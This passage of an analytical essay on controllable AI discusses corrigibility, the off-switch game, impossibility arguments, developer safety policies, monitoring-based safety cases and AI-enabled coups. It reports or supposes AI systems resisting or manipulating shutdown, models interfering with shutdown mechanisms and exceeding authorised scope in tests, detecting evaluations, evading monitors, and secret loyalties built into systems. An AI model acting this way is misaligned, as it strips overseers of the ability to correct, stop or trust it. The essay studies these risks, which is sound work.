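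*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reviews other distinctions between types of loss of control. Loss is active when a system undermines human control and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It can also happen quickly, through a takeover, or gradually, as many small weaknesses build up until some event triggers a collapse.

Controllable AI is mainly a remedy for active loss. An overseer who has stopped paying attention will not use the off switch, however well it works. Courts would also gain little if every system producing fake evidence obeyed its owner perfectly, because the forgers would be the ones in control. Chin and colleagues therefore insist on asking who is in control, and at what level.

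### Why a machine with a goal might avoid shutdown

An AI agent that chooses whatever best serves its goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. The agent also usually has a reason to keep people from changing its goal, even when it can tell that its programmers meant to give it a different one.

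*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system without this tendency "corrigible". A corrigible system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, preferably helps them do so, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or builds other systems. Corrigibility goes slightly beyond the lack of resistance required by the definition of controllable AI, because it includes some active help.

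Soares and colleagues prove that the obvious way to make an agent corrigible, rewarding it for shutting down when someone presses a button, can easily fail because the reward is too small or too large. As a made-up example, suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 to an agent and that its programmers will press the button half the time. The agent can influence them, reducing the chance of a press to 10% or raising it to 90%, but doing either lowers the value of the finished task to 9. The agent's expected value is then as follows.

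| Reward for shutting down | It leaves the programmers alone | It discourages a press | It provokes a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets no reward for being shut down, it does best by discouraging its programmers from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is 20, it does best by provoking them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. It leaves them alone only when shutdown is worth about as much as the task, but then it is indifferent to the button and has no reason to repair it if it breaks. Programmers would also have to keep the two values balanced as the agent's prospects changed.

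Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down on command, does not prevent or cause that command, builds only successors that also obey it, and otherwise does its task. They knew of no design that did all of this. They thought it better to remove an agent's reasons to deceive than to penalize deception, because an agent that still had a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalty did not cover.

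*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all of these requirements across a broad class of decision problems. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority. The agent uses its task reward only to choose among actions that the safety rewards rank equally, so success at the task can never make up for interfering with the off switch. The scheme still depends on defining the safety rewards correctly.

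These results concern idealised agents that maximise a fixed quantity, and today's language models may not be much like them. Still, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working on a task, in some cases after the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Critics replied that conflicting instructions might have confused the models. Either explanation is a problem for an overseer, though confusion should be easier to fix.

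### The off-switch game

Designers could leave a machine unsure what people want instead of rewarding it for accepting shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea with a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

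Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If she knows which it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by letting a perfectly rational human switch it off, because she does so only when its action would harm her. They also prove that the robot gains by leaving the decision to her whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

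Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly at a rate e, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off until e reaches 6/14, or about 0.43. A person who errs 43% of the time is barely better than chance, so deference seems robust. Even above that rate, the robot would only switch itself off.

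The result is less comforting if the robot is more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Error rate above which it stops deferring | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% | Acts without asking |

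A constant error rate is harsher than what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume. Their human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², deferring is best when

σ² × s > |μ| × P

where s is how steeply, on average, the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and P is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty in the robot and good judgement in the human both favour deference. Sometimes the robot should not defer at all. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer her a big red off switch.

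The model assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human, that it loses nothing by waiting for her and that they face only one decision. It also assumes that the robot can learn what she wants only from her choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfect, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but notes that a real exchange would probably take more than one step.

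The most important assumption is that the robot's uncertainty is about right. Suppose the true probability of a good action is 0.6, the robot puts it at 0.99, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts without asking, which is worth −2 on average, although deferring would have been worth 5.3. Its overconfidence removes the human's veto when she needs it. Soares and colleagues had already raised a similar objection. A system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right measure.

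*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that AI systems will mostly treat their goals as settled. Developers would then have to create the right kind of doubt about those goals deliberately, and they have a commercial reason to create too little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to the customer, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more available actions. Competition would therefore favour machines that ask less often.

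### Claims that control is impossible

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. One of its proofs concerns an AI that follows every order literally. If someone orders it to disobey, it breaks the order whether it obeys or not. The paradox is sound, but it shows only that no system can follow every conceivable order. Overseers do not need such a system, because they can withdraw a foolish order or shut the system down, as long as it accepts their later instructions.

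Yampolskiy argues more broadly that no arrangement can guarantee both complete safety and complete control. If people stay in control, some of them will give malicious or contradictory orders, but if a wiser machine decides for them, they are no longer in control. He concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". He does allow for compromises in which people give up some capability in return for control, and says such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. Few of his opponents would ask for more than that, so the dispute is largely about how much risk is tolerable.

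Yampolskiy thinks even a small risk is too much when failure could end humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning from an interview. He argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. He compares this to a perpetual motion machine. The arithmetic supports him, since a system with a 99% chance of staying under control each year has only a 37% chance of staying under control for a century. At 99.9% a year, the chance is 90%.

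An AI system can be controllable even if its software has bugs. Airliners fly safely with imperfect software because engineers find and fix the bugs. Overseers of an AI system could do the same as long as no bug stopped them from correcting it. Only the parts that keep correction possible would need to be nearly perfect. That is still very demanding, especially for a system that rewrites itself, but it is a much smaller task than removing every bug.

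*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for every program and input. The paper's proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that a tester existed that could tell whether any given program would harm people.
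2. Take any program T, and write a second program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people if and only if T stops, so the tester's verdict on it would reveal whether T stops.
4. The tester would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such tester can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody could reliably check in advance whether it would do harm.

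The proof is valid, and it shows that no single test gives the right answer for every program. It does not rule out proving that a particular AI system is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can see what a program will do if it just prints one sentence and stops.

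Developers can also avoid the programs that cause the trouble. A tester might answer "safe" or "don't know", and developers could run only the programs it called safe. This would reject many harmless programs, but no theorem rules it out. Time limits also help, because if T has to stop after a million steps, the tester can run it in isolation and watch what it does. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from a finite set of operations that designers have proved to be aligned, and requiring the system always to halt.

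Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this argument and reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems as hard as epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that those problems are not arbitrary either, so a machine could solve them without running arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate tests could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. In a 2016 preprint of their paper, they observe that people use smartphones every day without proof that launching an application won't start a nuclear war.

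A newer version of the argument concerns using one AI to supervise another. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a supervisor simple enough to verify would be too simple to notice violations, while a capable supervisor would itself need a supervisor, so adding layers never produces a final guarantee. This is a good reason not to expect certainty from AI supervision, but several imperfect layers can still reduce the risk if they do not all fail in the same way.

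The practical obstacles are worse than the theoretical ones. Nobody knows how to write "harms people" as a precise condition that a program could check, and companies train their leading models from data instead of assembling them from proven parts. CSER concedes that complex programs can have dangerous consequences that their makers did not intend. Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. It remains an open question whether engineers can build a controllable system much more capable than people.

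### What developers could do by late 2026

A company can switch off the computers that run its own models, but not other people's copies of a model it has published. Training is supposed to meet the rest of the definition. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may object openly or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it is not supposed to resist correction by illegitimate means. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should not adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as a goal. Chin and colleagues report that the safety policies of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI also address loss of control. Meta's policy concentrates on failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems, while xAI measures tendencies such as deception.

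Results have fallen short of these aims. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a failure of direction, because overseers cannot direct a system that exceeds the limits they set, but it does not show that the model would have resisted shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had also gone beyond the task OpenAI gave them.

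The shelving also shows that a company's own tests can reveal before release that a model is not controllable. But a passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one, because models such as Astra can often detect that they are being tested.

Some researchers want developers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments an AI developer could make. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, are strong enough to prevent one. It could also argue that the system is trustworthy even though it could do great harm, or that other AI systems that have earned people's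 trust judge it safe.

The case that an AI system is controllable can rest on outside measures that confine it, and such a case can hold even if the model would resist its overseers if it could. Suppose that monitors catch 90% of forbidden actions and that the developer stops the model the first time they catch one. If a single action could cause the harm, the model has a 10% chance of succeeding. If the harm takes five actions, and the monitors' misses are independent, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. It is doubtful that the misses are independent, because whatever caused the monitors to miss one action may cause them to miss the next. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, since a more intelligent system might find a way around limits that had seemed solid. Monitoring is more convincing as a safeguard against mistakes in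 training.

An argument from trustworthiness bears more directly on controllability, but it is harder to support. The developer has to show that the model would accept correction in situations more serious than any that testers can safely create, and good behaviour in less serious ones is only indirect evidence of this.

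## Whether slow institutions make controllable AI necessary

Slow institutions might not make controllable AI necessary, even if engineers can build it. Wiener, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and McGinnis all argued that people or governments would be too slow, and drew conclusions about which kind of AI to build. Most recommended something other than controllable AI.

### Wiener's fast machine

Wiener thought the trouble was that people and machines work on different time scales. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands its methods, so criticism of them comes too late. Being able to stop the machine is then not enough, because people may not know that they should. He compared such people to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position. In another example, a man who programs his bottle factory for maximum output goes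 bankrupt because he makes a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

The factory owner was ruined even though he could have switched off his machines on any day of those six months, which made them controllable by definition. Wiener argued that anyone using a machine too fast to interfere with should first make sure that its purpose is the one they really want, which is a demand for aligned AI. He applied the same reasoning to machines that might one day run a nuclear war. Designers would have to train such a machine on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while destroying the country.

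Wiener also doubted that people could keep a very intelligent machine obedient. He wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and submissive, but that nobody can be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. If he was right, controls would fail just when a machine became most capable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a slave has interests that his master overrides, whereas designers have at least some influence over what a machine is trying to do.

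Four months later, Arthur Samuel, the engineer who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener's warnings in *Science*. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes it as part of the industry's resistance to the warnings. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel argues that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

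Samuel may have been right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on their having one, since the bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" can also include the behaviour that worries people most. A robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee has derived that step from the order to fetch it. Samuel's claim that a machine follows rules specified by the programmer was truer of the programs of 1960 than of today's models, which companies train from data.

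Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still thought these fears "largely unjustified". He was drafting comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, which had been reassuring because Wiener then believed that computers would remain far simpler than the brain. Samuel acknowledged that the gap had narrowed greatly but kept the reassuring conclusion. Twenty years without a disaster was weak evidence for that conclusion, since the computers of 1981 could do very little without people telling them how.

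### AI as a defence against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than people and redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed them and could prevent such catastrophes. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005.

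These dates reflected a forecast that Yudkowsky had sent to a mailing list in March 1999. Den Otter's reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), quotes him as giving humanity "no more than a 30% chance" of surviving. He expected nanotechnological war before 2015, but thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI. When another member said the discussion looked bizarre to an outsider, Yudkowsky (1999), in a post also titled *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, and asked why it shouldn't be 10%, 70% or 95%. That is a fair reason not to dismiss a high probability, but it doesn't support any particular one.

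There has been no such war. The failed forecast matters because it determined how much danger from AI people should have accepted. Suppose that a safe AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology altogether. People can either rush, so that AI comes first, or develop AI carefully and let nanotechnology come first. Let n be the chance of a catastrophe from nanotechnology, a the chance of one from carefully developed AI, and r the chance of one from rushed AI. Rushing is the safer choice if

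r < 1 − (1 − n)(1 − a)

If a is 10% and n is 70%, people should rush even if the rushed AI has a 72% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a stays at 10% but n is 2%, they should rush only if that chance is below about 12%. The 70% figure is roughly Yudkowsky's forecast if all the danger came from nanotechnology. Overestimating the danger from nanotechnology can therefore justify a lot of recklessness about AI.

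Bostrom's version of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002) does not depend on those dates. He thought that superintelligence could advise people on policy and speed up work on nanotechnological defences, which would shorten the period when dangerous replicators existed before defences against them did. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. If both technologies are coming and people can influence the order, this is a good reason to develop AI first. It is not a reason to hurry if nanotechnology is far off, as it seems to be after forty years without an assembler.

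An AI could defend people against replicators without accepting shutdown. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a friendly AI that would willingly design defences against dangerous nanotechnology but refuse to design weapons, whoever asked. He regarded talk of "controlling AIs" as a sign of an adversarial attitude, and thought that if an AI stopped wanting to be friendly, its makers had already lost. Bostrom's version is compatible with either kind of AI, since a superintelligence that only advised officials, and stopped when they told it to, could still design defences.

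### McGinnis's research programme

McGinnis came closest to arguing from slow institutions in the sense of step 4. He believed that neither a ban nor a treaty could restrain AI, so he wanted the US government to fund friendly AI instead, meaning AI with human-like abilities that would not decide on its own to harm people.

He thought people feared AI partly because they imagined it as human. Evolution favoured animals that put their own welfare first, but AI need not have that history, so it need not seek power. He allowed that developers might breed AI systems by making them compete, or that a will to power might emerge in some other way. He thought indifference to human welfare was a more likely problem, but that programmers could fix it by making the machine give weight to human values. He underestimated the difficulty, because a machine does not need evolved instincts to resist shutdown.

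McGinnis admitted that officials did not know enough to write requirements for friendly AI, or even to define it well enough to offer a prize. He therefore suggested grants like the NIH's for medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The program would start with a small budget, which would grow if the work succeeded. If the funded systems kept a lead in computing power, they could help find ways to counter more dangerous ones.

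A government can fund research much more easily than it can stop it, because it needs nobody's agreement to make a grant. So it can be reasonable to distrust institutions as regulators and still rely on one to choose the right research. But a developer with enough money of its own can ignore the grant panels.

| Writer | What is too slow | Proposed response | Kind of AI this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
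| Wiener | People supervising a fast machine | Give it the right purpose from the start | Aligned |
| Yudkowsky | Defences against nanotechnology | Build a friendly AI first | Aligned, and free to refuse orders |
| Bostrom | Defences against nanotechnology | Develop superintelligence first | Either |
| McGinnis | Regulators and treaties | Fund research on friendly AI | Aligned, at least enough not to choose to harm people |

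Slower oversight strengthens the case for aligned AI. If people will always notice a problem too late, being able to correct a machine is worth little to them, and they have to hope that its aims are good. The case for controllable AI is that people may give a machine the wrong aims without realising it, so they should keep the ability to change them. That ability only helps if overseers are fast enough to use it.

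### The premises missing from step 5

Four further premises would be needed to get from unreliable institutions to the conclusion that developers must make advanced AI controllable:

- Engineers can build controllable AI.
- Every relevant developer includes the controls.
- The overseers can notice trouble and act in time.
- No other response is better.

The previous section found no proof that engineers can or cannot make a system controllable if it is much more capable than people. Even if engineers can, the other three premises raise problems.

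The argument starts from the premise that people are slow, which also makes it difficult for them to act in time. An off switch does not make anyone notice a problem sooner, and even a perfect one would not have shortened the 84-day delay in the Medicare case. Controllable AI helps most when the overseers are close to the system. A company's engineers can stop a model within minutes if they are watching it, and an automatic monitor can be faster still. But someone has to decide beforehand what should set off the monitor, and accept that it will sometimes stop harmless work.

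If "must" means that controllable AI is strictly necessary, the claim that no other response is better is hard to defend, because people could instead delay advanced AI, strengthen their defences, or build only systems too limited to resist anyone. The last option resembles Phoenix and Drexler's proposal to build nanofactories instead of free-living replicators. Step 5 is more plausible if it claims only that people who do build powerful general systems should make them controllable.

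### If one developer leaves the controls out

Suppose ten developers have AI systems that could each cause irreparable harm on their own, and each developer independently has a 5% chance of omitting the controls, whether to save money, to move faster or by mistake. The chance that all ten include them is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one omits them is about 40%. This result depends on the number of developers and how careful each one is.

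| Chance that each developer omits the controls | 10 developers | 30 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

The figures are invented, and real developers influence one another. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance that at least one omitted the controls would be 5%, the same as for a single developer. But a race could make them all more careless at once, and then 5% would be too low. Each developer also makes the choice again with every new model.

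In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky expected that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of it, so a careful project would lose little ground to a careless one. But he thought that if developers had enough computing power to breed AI by directed evolution, friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might then survive with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". If each project independently has a 5% chance of skipping the friendliness work, the probability that none does is 60% for ten projects and 0.6% for a hundred.

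The leading safe systems could protect everyone from unsafe ones, as McGinnis and Yudkowsky both hoped, so that a few careless developers would matter less. This works only if defence is easier than attack, or if the careful developers stay well ahead. Someone would also have to authorise one company's AI to act against another's, perhaps in a foreign country. An AI that made that decision without permission would be out of its overseers' control.

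Otherwise, somebody has to make developers include the controls. If inspections and penalties reduced each developer's chance of omitting them from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one omission among ten developers would fall from 40% to about 5%. But an institution would have to inspect and punish, so built-in control still depends on slow institutions for AI, as it did for replicators. It may make their job easier, because a regulator would only have to check for certain features before release, rather than foresee everything a system might do.

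Even this check may be difficult. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* contrasts friendly AI with the Foresight Institute's guidelines for replicators, one of which recommends encrypting the copying instructions so that a copying error would scramble them. An inspector can easily see whether a designer has followed this guideline. Yudkowsky compared a law requiring friendliness to one requiring programmers to write modular code (code divided into well-separated parts). Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He thought informal pressure from colleagues would work better than formal rules.

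Controllability is probably easier to inspect than friendliness, because an inspector can order a system to stop and see whether it does. But a model may detect that it is being tested. Relying on informal pressure was more plausible in 2001, when few people were trying to build general AI, than it would be among companies competing for customers.

### Three built-in controls and who required them

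Engineers have added controls to dangerous or sensitive technologies before. Three well-known cases differ mainly in whether anyone could compel people to use them.

In December 1960, members of a US congressional committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop unauthorised use. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory were working on a lock that would prevent a weapon from arming until someone entered a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, later known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

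Some officers disliked the locks because they might prevent the use of a weapon in war. But the president had more authority over the weapons than any AI regulator has over AI, since the government had paid for every weapon and commanded the people who handled them. Even so, the locks spread unevenly, and the navy's ballistic missile submarines had no comparable outside control until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the air force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which the air force denies. If Blair was right, the people in charge of a control can defeat it without touching the hardware. No unauthorised nuclear explosion has occurred, but nobody knows how much the locks contributed to that.

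The biological case came out of Asilomar. NIH required some experiments to use weakened bacteria, with a target of no more than one in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama in Birmingham spent over a year disabling a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which they named chi-1776. It could not make one component of its cell wall, so it burst unless someone supplied that component. An early version survived anyway by producing a protective slime, so the team had to remove that ability too.

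Biologists used chi-1776, for instance in some early work on cloning insulin genes, because NIH required such a strain. It was slow and hard to grow, and they largely went back to hardier strains when NIH relaxed its rules. The control worked in the sense that people used it and no escape caused known harm, but its use depended on the rule. The slime also shows why the first version of a built-in control may not be good enough. Curtiss had the advantage that he could test his bacteria repeatedly without endangering anyone.

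The Clipper chip had no such backing. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to let people encrypt telephone calls without shutting out the police. The National Security Agency had designed the encryption. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. The government adopted the system as a standard for its own use but did not require private companies to use it.

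Most potential buyers rejected the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but gave the US government a way to decrypt them. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that American officials could tap, and anyone could get strong encryption software without the back door. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. The chip checked the data that investigators needed with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could try random values until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The government had largely abandoned the chip by 1996.

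These cases fit the adoption problem well. Kennedy could give orders, NIH could withhold grants, and the promoters of the Clipper chip could only persuade. The controls also differed in whom they protected. The locks and the weakened bacteria protected their users along with everyone else, whereas the Clipper chip gave the government access to its users' communications. Buyers sometimes choose a built-in control without a law requiring it, as they did when Elisha Otis began selling lifts with a safety brake in the 1850s.

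AI developers have similar commercial reasons to want some control. Customers will not pay for an agent that ignores instructions, and a company wants to be able to stop its own model. Competition may therefore produce systems that obey in ordinary use. But it gives a company less reason to pay for controls that would matter only in a rare emergency, or to let an outsider use its controls against its wishes. Regulators should expect the most difficulty in these cases. A government override for AI, for example, could meet the same resistance as the Clipper chip, partly because people would reasonably fear how its holders would use it.

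### Nielsen's objection

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that making AI controllable would remove the main danger, even if every developer did it. In *ASI existential risk: Reconsidering Alignment as a Goal* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from the power that a deep understanding of nature gives people, whether or not machines escape their control. A superintelligent system might discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe, such as Bostrom's home-made nuclear bomb. A perfectly obedient AI could give such a recipe to anyone authorised to ask for it, and switching the AI off would not make a published recipe secret again.

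Nielsen also argues that work on alignment and control can speed up the development of dangerous systems. People buy AI that does what they ask, so research that makes models more obedient attracts customers and investment. There is good evidence for this, since safety researchers helped develop the method of training a model on human judgements of its answers, which helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

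The best reply to his first point is that overseers can use control to prevent discoveries as well as to obtain them. They can tell a controllable system to stop, to avoid studying certain pathogens, or to withhold dangerous results from users. An uncontrollable system might find the same dangerous results, and nobody could make it stop. Any solution in which people keep using very capable AI therefore has to include control.

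This reply succeeds only if the overseers want to be careful and can recognise a dangerous discovery. It fails for published models, because users can train them to ignore restrictions. It also fails if one of many overseers is reckless, so the adoption calculation applies to overseers as well. If ten governments each had a controllable system, one of them could still get a recipe for ruin by asking its system for it. Nielsen is right that controllability does not solve the problem of misuse.

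His point about speed depends on what the research achieves. Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping control, and a piece of research halves this chance but brings the technology forward by a year. The research is still harmful if people would have used the lost year to reduce the danger of misuse, or some other danger, by more than five percentage points. Nobody can measure these numbers, but some kinds of research clearly reduce risk more than others for the same speed-up. A method for checking whether a model will accept shutdown has little appeal to ordinary customers, so it probably speeds up development much less than a method for making the model more helpful.

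### Why controls are worth more when institutions are fast

In practice, controllable AI and institutions depend on each other, although Step 5 presents controllable AI as a substitute for institutions that are too slow. Suppose officials notice a dangerous system and order its shutdown in time with probability p, and the system then stops with probability q. The probability that they shut it down in time is p × q.

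| Chance of a timely order (p) | Success if the system stops half the time | Success if it always stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 80% |

The same improvement in the system adds 10 percentage points when officials are slow, 40 when they are fast, and nothing when they always act too late. The same reasoning applies to a company's own staff if p is also the chance that they act in time. Controllability and institutions are what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Slow institutions therefore make controllable AI less useful, which is the opposite of what step 5 suggests.

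This supports a weaker conclusion that fits the weak reading of step 4. Institutions will struggle to control advanced AI unless developers make it controllable, and developers are unlikely to do so reliably unless institutions require it. For example, California's proposed emergency orders would need a companion rule requiring working shutdown controls before release, and legislators would have to pass it before someone built a system that needed those controls.

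## Who should hold control over advanced AI

A law that requires shutdown controls must also specify who may use them. Controllable AI is under the control of its "authorised overseers", and by that definition an overseer could be a dictator. Some critics accept that engineers can build controllable systems but think that doing so would be dangerous or wrong. Others agree that people are too slow to govern fast technologies and conclude that AI should hold the authority instead.

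### Rulers who no longer need helpers

Seizing power has always taken many people's help, and they can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in August 1991, elite units did not carry out the plan to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies long-term futures, explains that armies and civil services consist of people, and that taxes on people's wages and production pay for both. He thinks autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres may soon let a government do without people's cooperation.

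Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots passed every security test and turned on the government after the army had deployed them. A few insiders could also keep the best models to themselves and use them for hacking, planning and weapons design until nobody could resist.

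Nobody has used AI to stage a coup, and machines cannot yet replace an army, but replacing even some human helpers would make a plot easier to keep secret. If a plan needs 100 officers and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, it has a 13% chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number of officers to ten, that chance rises to 82%. Making AI more reliably obedient increases this danger, because a perfectly obedient machine would obey an order to fire on a crowd, which a soldier might refuse to do.

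Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to forbid their systems from helping anyone seize power, and to have auditors check those systems for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their strongest models with several independent groups, so that no faction has sole access. They want governments to buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier and to oversee AI companies more closely.

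A system that refuses to help with a coup can still be controllable, as long as it accepts correction and shutdown. However, a plotter who can retrain the system can also remove its refusal, so no one should be able to retrain it alone. Suppose five officials hold keys, each independently has a 10% chance of joining a plot, and each has an 80% chance of being reachable in time in an emergency.

| Keys needed to give an order | Chance that plotters hold enough keys | Chance of reaching enough officials in time |
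|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of the five keys makes the system much safer and only slightly slower to control. Requiring all five would bring back the delays that built-in control was meant to remove. The numbers are invented, and they would be far too optimistic if one president appointed all five officials. It may also make sense to require fewer keys to stop a system than to retrain it, though a plotter might then use the off switch to disable a country's defences.

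### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, these institutions have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system obeys its owner. The effects also spread between institutions, since companies that grow rich from automated work can use the money to influence laws.

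In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that presents his own views rather than the company's, Ball imagines a business whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people do, even people helped by AI. If human managers only slow the business down, competition gives them and the owners a strong reason to step back. If this happened across the economy, markets could end up serving the demands of machines as much as those of people.

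*Machine organizations* argues that managers may be unable to stop automation before it replaces them, because other people appoint them and may find them uncompetitive. A board that wants to keep its chief executive out of loyalty has to explain the cost to shareholders. In New Humanist's *How AI prevents progress* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor stresses that when people lose power in this way, human institutions have decided to replace them. An off switch does not remedy that decision, because the people who hold it want the machines running.

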